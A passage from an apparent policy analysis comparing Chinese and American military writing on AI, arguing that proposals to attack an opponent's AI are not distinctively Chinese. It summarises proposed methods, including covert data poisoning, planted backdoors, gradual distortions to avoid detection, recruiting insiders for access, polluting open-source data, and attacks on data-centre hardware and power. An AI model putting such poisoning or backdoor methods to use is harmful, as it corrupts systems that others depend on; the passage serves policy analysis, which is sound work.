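Analysts also tend to check Chinese writing against their own concerns. Wang and colleagues compared PLA writing with Western work on AI risk and identified possible "blind spots", such as escalation. The comparison is useful, but it can only reveal gaps in the Chinese writing. A similar review that started from Chinese concerns, such as whether AI is politically reliable, might find gaps in the American literature.

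American assumptions about a race with China are another example. The introduction to the translation of Rong and Hu's article questions these assumptions, citing a US congressional commission's November 2024 recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A reader who already believes in the race will notice Rong and Hu's prediction about AGI weapons and may pass over their doubts about controlling such weapons.

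Analysts can also go wrong by assuming that China is completely different. De Caro argues that dogmatic organisations build flawed software, and that the PLA's "indoctrinated" young programmers must therefore be making exploitable mistakes. His main evidence is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced historically absurd pictures such as black Nazi soldiers. Since Gemini is American, its failure gives little reason to expect Chinese AI in particular to be weak.

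### The same proposals in English

One way to test a claim about China is to look for the same thing elsewhere. Chinese officers recommend poisoning and deceiving an opponent's AI, but Americans do too, sometimes in more detail, so these recommendations are not distinctively Chinese.

Aaron Conti, a US Army major and military lawyer, sets out a plan for covert data poisoning in a June 2025 Lieber Institute post, naming China and Russia as the adversaries. His methods include mislabelling training examples, planting backdoors, and adding small distortions gradually to avoid notice. Access is the hardest part of poisoning a military model, and Conti proposes using spies to get it. They would infiltrate a laboratory, a contractor or a store of training data, or recruit an adversary's engineer. He also sees an opportunity in the many Chinese AI researchers who study in the United States.

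Conti thinks the operation could begin in peacetime, after the president had approved it and Congress had been told. He also warns that China might retaliate, and that American forces are exposed because they use open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned Chinese weapon killed civilians, he adds, China could blame the United States.

De Caro's proposals, which came two months before Kang and Li's article, resemble theirs even more closely, covering data, algorithms and computing power. To pollute the data, he would give American weapons ambiguous names, so that a search for a new fighter returned thousands of pages about a celebrity. He compares this to chaff, the strips of foil that overloaded German radar in the Second World War, but the comparison is imperfect because a language model can often use the surrounding words to tell an aircraft from a person. He would also look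 for flaws in the software and attack the hardware through its chips, its power supply and the pumps that cool data centres.

He goes further than Kang and Li do in Defense One's report. After describing the bombing of German rocket scientists and the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, he writes that advances in AI that become existential threats "may be dealt with in similar fashion". Americans have therefore publicly proposed the kind of attack that some Chinese researchers fear on their computing centres and power plants.

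The Foreign Policy Research Institute also proposes putting false indicators into open sources that Chinese models use, and manoeuvring unpredictably to make the models' predictions less reliable. *Penetrating Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Antiaccess/Area Denial*, from a US Air Force journal, recommends ways to overcome Chinese defences that use AI to recognise targets from several sources of data. The evidence from Taiwan is more limited. Its defence ministry translated Tangredi's article, which is mainly about protecting one's own AI from deception, and Wang Pengcheng's study is about how Chinese military AI affects Taiwan's defence.

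Americans also provide examples of caution and of overconfidence:

| Attitude | Chinese example | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the opponent's AI | Kang and Li | Conti and de Caro |
| Keep people in charge | Yang Lan | The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
| Expect too much of AI | Zhang and Meng | The defence officials whom Tangredi criticises |

Tangredi complains that American officials demand as much AI as possible without understanding what it can do. He compares them to Admiral Ernest King, who reportedly said early in the Second World War that he didn't know what logistics was but that the navy needed some too.

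A Chinese analyst could misread Conti just as easily and report that the US Army plans to recruit Chinese students to poison data, even though the Lieber Institute states that its authors speak only for themselves.

To show that China is unusual, an analyst would have to compare how much each military writes about attacking AI, who writes it, and what happens afterwards. Nobody has published such a comparison for counter-AI operations. On military AI more broadly, Wang and colleagues conclude that the PLA's interests "do not differ markedly" from those of other countries, though they think China has extra reasons for confidence because it sees a rare chance to overtake the United States and believes in its humanoid robot industry.
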